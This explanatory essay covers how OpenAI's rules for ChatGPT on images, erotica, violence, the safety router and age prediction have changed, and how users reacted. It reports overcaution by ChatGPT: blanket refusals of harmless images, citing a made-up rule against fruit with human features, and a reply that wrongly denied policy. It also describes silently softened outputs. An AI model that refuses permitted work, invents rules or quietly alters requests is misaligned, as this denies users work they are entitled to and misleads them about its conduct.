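OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023 and tried to prevent it from making any picture of a public figure. PetaPixel's *Paying ChatGPT Customers Now Have Access to DALL-E 3* (2023) reported that OpenAI had tested whether the model could make "convincingly misleading images". One user of ChatGPT's DALL-E could not use the names of Elon Musk or the podcaster Joe Rogan but could use those of other famous people, and suspected the developers of personal bias. An incomplete safeguard would produce the same pattern without any bias.

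The limits had their largest known effect before the US election of November 2024. To prevent misinformation, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates, according to a CNBC report that Gao and colleagues cite. The total doesn't show how many of those pictures would have deceived anyone, because a ban on all pictures of public figures blocks a cartoon of a candidate on a surfboard as well as a fake photograph of one taking a bribe.

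In March 2025 OpenAI dropped the general ban and let its new image generator depict adult public figures, subject to the rules on violence, hate and sexual content. Public figures could ask OpenAI to exclude them. OpenAI wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company was moving from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm, and that its staff "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Jang argued that broad bans feel safest to a company because it sees the harm from a bad picture but never sees the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents.

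This is close to what users had been saying for two years. But the exclusion list protects only people who know about it and use it. One reader of Jang's post asked what OpenAI would offer people who are not public figures.

By 2026, more realistic images had made deepfakes a greater concern. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, states that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people break OpenAI's usage policies. It also lists religious satire among the things the system should guard against, even though OpenAI had defended satire in 2025. In *Feature Request*, on OpenAI's forum, tong-118 asked for a "fine art" exception that would treat traditional art showing public figures differently from photorealistic images. A painted portrait is less likely to be mistaken for evidence, but a filter would have to distinguish fine art from other images,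 and a humiliating painting can still harm its subject.

### Copyrighted characters and artists' styles

OpenAI's rules on artistic style have been harder to apply than to state. According to *About DALL·E 3*, OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. It kept that rule in March 2025, calling it a conservative response to artists' concerns while it learned how they used the new generator.

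Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* reported that ChatGPT could now imitate the styles of animation studios such as Studio Ghibli, and pictures in the Ghibli style spread across the internet. But PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* described a TechSpot test in which ChatGPT refused to redraw the cover photograph of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* in that style, citing "specific copyrighted content".

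This distinction has some logic, since copying a particular work is usually a clearer legal risk than imitating a general style. But a studio's style is also the work of individual artists, some of them living, and the distinction does little to address the concerns of people who object to imitation itself. Other users have complained that the system is too strict. In the forum thread about the kitten, one said it flagged small edits for copyright on a picture it had made seconds earlier.

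In April 2026 a reporter asked Images 2.0 for a tortoiseshell cat in the pixel-art style of the third-generation Pokémon games, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* published the result. One success can't establish what the rule was. The safety tests for Images 2.5 don't establish it either, because they have no separate category for copyright or style.

### Violence, sex and children

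OpenAI designed its 2023 safeguards to limit "violent, adult, or hateful content" in general. One user of ChatGPT's DALL-E argued that violence and some nudity should be fine if the picture was not photorealistic, because both are common in art. In March 2025, OpenAI largely adopted this view on violence, generally allowing it in artistic and fictional pictures and trying to prevent photorealistic gore only in certain contexts. It also allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings.

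OpenAI still prohibited sexual pictures. Its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) listed sexual deepfakes and child abuse material first among the images it would continue to block, and described especially strong safeguards against nudity and graphic violence in pictures of real people.

OpenAI accepts more false positives where children are concerned. At the March 2025 launch, it barred users from editing photographs of children and used a classifier to identify them. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults, and a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so a young-looking adult might be unable to edit a holiday photograph.

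The tests of Images 2.5 show how differently the system now handles sex and violence. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and the "Sunburst" version of the model gave these results:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.5% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.6% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.4% |

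Most of the sexual prompts were blocked, while most of the violent ones produced a picture that OpenAI's automated grader rated safe. Part of the reason may be safe completion, a technique that OpenAI described for Images 2.0. In its "thinking" mode, the model used this technique to turn forbidden picture requests into acceptable ones. Before filtering, it produced rule-breaking pictures in 6.7% of attempts in that mode, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

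An artist may well prefer a toned-down battle scene to an error message. But if ChatGPT removes the blood without saying so, the artist has the same complaint as the r/ChatGPT member whose hero could never lose a fight, and can't cite a refusal as evidence.

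## OpenAI's rules for adult users, from the Model Spec to the shelved adult mode

OpenAI restricts explicit text as well as explicit pictures, but it has also said that it wants to give adults more freedom. Both positions date from the first draft of the Model Spec, in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists a flat ban on "not safe for work" content among the draft's rules. But the draft also raised the possibility of allowing some of this content, and Altman then endorsed the idea on Reddit.

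OpenAI's draft *Large Language Model Spec* was guidance for the people who produce training data, and OpenAI had not yet used it in that form. Its guidance on needless refusals was mostly aspirational. It said ChatGPT should assume that users mean well and be as helpful as possible "without overstepping". OpenAI thought an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule behind it, but had found that this could sound preachy. ChatGPT also cited rules that didn't exist, such as a ban on pictures of fruit with human features.

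In February 2025 OpenAI expanded the Model Spec to 63 pages. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* described a move away from extreme caution on sensitive topics. Most of the new text set defaults that users and developers could override, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the emphasis on users' freedom. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz summarised the rules as prohibiting only sexual content involving minors outright. Erotica for adults remained restricted, but the restriction now depended on context.

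### Why users can't unlock erotica by asking

Every instruction in the Model Spec has a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025 have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Even a hint can override a guideline, so asking for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

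In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI put its rule on erotica at the system level. Users and developers can't override rules at this level, but OpenAI can by adding its own message to the conversation. It gives a user's age as one reason to vary these rules. OpenAI could therefore introduce an adult mode without rewriting its most fundamental rules, as long as it knew which accounts belonged to adults.

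The rule bars ChatGPT from generating erotica or extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such content is appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply declines the explicit part and writes a tamer version. A short story would seem to be an artistic context, so a novelist could reasonably conclude that the example forbids what the rule permits. Novelists get more help with scenes they have already written, because ChatGPT is allowed to translate or correct explicit text that a user pastes in.

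In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that some harmful requests required "refusal or extra caution". By October, it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion", which matched the training method it had adopted for GPT-5. Under the October version of the Model Spec, ChatGPT should not flatly refuse when a voter asks it to challenge their choice of candidate. It should give general arguments for the other side, without tailoring them to the voter.

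Some of these rules prohibit the lectures that users complain about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, where demanding an ethical justification before helping would be a violation. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. But it concedes that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and models apply their training in unintended ways.

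The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Disputes about fiction and sex are mostly about difficult cases, and Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't help with such cases.

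Few reactions to the Model Spec on r/ChatGPT are on record, apart from the questions put to Altman in 2024. OpenAI reported that "many users and developers" supported a "grown-up mode" after the first draft, but did not say how many or on which forum. Most members probably argue about the replies they get without ever having opened the Model Spec.

### The safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI had announced this "real-time router" on 2 September. Many users only noticed it later that month. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the system might switch models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional.

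OpenAI built the router to improve how ChatGPT responded to people in acute distress. At first the router sent their messages to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company was under pressure over such conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had taken his own life in April 2025, and his family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times.

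Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages. But users couldn't turn it off or easily tell when it happened. "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance," wrote one user, who called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Nield found many such threads on Reddit but named no subreddit, so they can't all be attributed to r/ChatGPT.

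A rerouted message still gets an answer, so it isn't a refusal. Many users might not have minded a careful reply to a message about suicide. Paying users objected because they had bought a choice of models and OpenAI was overriding it without telling them. The router's mistakes were also hard to prove, since someone who mentioned a funeral in passing might notice only that ChatGPT had become more guarded.

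Similar anger had followed the removal of GPT-4o in August. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 X posts from 381 accounts in the campaign against it. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other tasks. Paying customers complained especially about the loss of choice, and one user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches a plate away. The campaign was on X and began before the router, but it helps explain why a hidden switch provoked already suspicious users.

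On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, and began sending distressed users to it instead of to a reasoning model. The company said the updated model responded to them as well as the reasoning model did. It also said ChatGPT would still tell users which model was active if they asked, though this doesn't let them refuse a switch.

### How widespread the anger was

In November 2025, the month it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI held a question session on r/OpenAI, a separate forum from r/ChatGPT. The session drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes. The downvotes show that many people there were annoyed with OpenAI, but not why, and those who voted or commented were a tiny sample of ChatGPT's users.

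*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. The study used a language model to classify the attitude of posts that named a single AI system. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The share for Anthropic, a competitor, fell from 49% to 27% in the last two years of that period, so the rise was not simply a result of Reddit users tiring of chatbots.

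GPT-5 did OpenAI more harm than any other release, with the share of negative posts 10.3 percentage points higher after it than before. Complaints about limitations and censorship became less common after GPT-5.1, as did complaints about removed features. Part of that fall may have been people getting used to the router, which had arrived only weeks before GPT-5.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues pooled the subreddits, so their results can't isolate r/ChatGPT. They also warn that people who post in these communities are probably more technically engaged than ordinary users and quicker to adopt new tools.

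### Altman's promise to adults

On 14 October 2025, Altman conceded much of the users' case in a post on X. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said that new safety tools would let the company relax most of the restrictions, and that in December it would allow erotica for verified adults as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults".

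The erotica got nearly all the attention. Altman wrote the next day that erotica was only one example of giving adults more freedom, and that OpenAI was not loosening its mental health policies.

The confusion mattered because two groups of users wanted different things. Those who wanted erotica needed OpenAI to change a rule, while those who wanted fewer interruptions in ordinary talk, or a battle scene with casualties, mostly needed it to apply its existing rules more accurately. An adult mode would have done little for someone whose chat about a bad week at work kept triggering the router. In the sample of r/ChatGPT posts that Dai and colleagues studied from that November, posts about censorship were nearly three times as common as posts about sexual content.

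It was also unclear what the first group would get. In the thread *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* on OpenAI's own forum, one user reported a GPT-5 response that ruled out explicit content permanently, despite Altman's post. ChatGPT is a poor source on OpenAI's plans, but the user also reasonably asked what OpenAI would count as erotica.

### Two delays and a retreat

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch again, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the reasons:

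- Engineers struggled to make models produce explicit text reliably after training them to avoid it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also wrote scenes involving incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.
- Advisers feared that sexual chats would foster unhealthy attachments. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission.
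- Some investors saw a risk to the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside".
- In internal tests, the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.

OpenAI said only that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Next Web suggests the investors may have been decisive. That is plausible but hard to check from outside. Most of the listed objections are to explicit sex, so they give OpenAI no reason to keep refusing milder fiction.

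In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that adult mode still had no launch date and that the old restrictions on erotica applied. OpenAI had not launched it by early December.

### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI kept the age checks it had planned to use for adult mode. Two weeks after announcing the router, it said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. It began using age prediction on 20 January 2026. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it presented the system partly as a way to "treat adults like adults".

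The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. It can override the date of birth a user gave. Soon after the worldwide launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put some adults in the restricted mode and that they resented having to prove their age.

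On 18 August 2026 OpenAI turned those restrictions into a separate product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system judges to be under 18, is placed in it automatically. It limits graphic violence and explicit sexual content, and blocks sexual roleplay. ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings.

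Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for children, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that promised safeguards did not work as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026). An adult whom OpenAI misjudges as 16 could therefore be refused a violent chapter of a novel, even though the safeguards still fail to protect some real 16-year-olds.

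### Adult autonomy and the people at risk

The argument for more freedom starts from how few conversations are dangerous. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. On these figures, well over 99% of users show none of these signs in a given week, yet the restrictions apply to all of them.

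OpenAI's own principles support these users. In the Model Spec, it promises to maximize their autonomy where that is safe and feasible, and says it wants to avoid being paternalistic. Erotica about fictional adults is easy to find elsewhere, and smaller companies already sell AI versions of it, so OpenAI's refusal to write it is more certain to protect the company's reputation than to protect anyone from erotica.

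But among every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people showing signs of suicidal planning each week. A needless interruption wastes a novelist's time and annoys them, while a bad reply to someone in crisis may contribute to a death. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had done so. These allegations don't prove that ChatGPT caused harm, and neither do OpenAI's figures, which measure signs of distress in conversations. But the company doesn't need such proof to justify taking extra care with these users.

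This is a good argument for a router that recognises distress, but a much weaker one for blocking a sex scene requested by somebody who shows no sign of distress. OpenAI's advisers link the two cases by arguing that users may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that flirts and find it harder to leave. That is plausible, and OpenAI says it wants to research the question.

Some critics think adults have too little protection. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. Elgan overstates this, because in October 2025 OpenAI added a root rule against language that fosters isolation or emotional reliance, which covers users of all ages. But the stricter ban on romantic language applies only to teenagers, even though such language can also harm lonely adults.

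### What age checks can settle

Age checks look like the obvious compromise, with strict rules for children and loose ones for adults. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose ChatGPT had 100 million users, a tenth of them teenagers, and age prediction was wrong about 10% of each group:

| Users | Treated as under 18 | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million teenagers | 9 million | 1 million |
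| 90 million adults | 9 million | 81 million |

Half of the people in the teen version would be adults, and a million teenagers would have access to adult mode. OpenAI could catch more of those teenagers by setting the system to classify more users as minors, but it would then misclassify more adults.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults whom the system has mistaken for minors can verify their age at any time through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age, so adults with eligible accounts can also verify to stop OpenAI from guessing their age from their habits. Misjudged adults who decline to verify can keep using ChatGPT with a teenager's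 restrictions.

Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults have no reason to appeal. OpenAI could catch more of them by requiring ID from everyone who wants adult content, but then every adult would give up some privacy because of the system's mistakes, and a leaked record linking a real identity to an interest in erotica would be unusually embarrassing. Some adults would accept that for erotica, but far fewer would for a battle scene, which the rules already allow.

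Even a perfect age check would not settle the dispute over the router. OpenAI could confirm from a passport that a user is 40 without knowing whether a long conversation about loneliness is helping them, so it would still have to decide when to interrupt an adult who has asked it not to.
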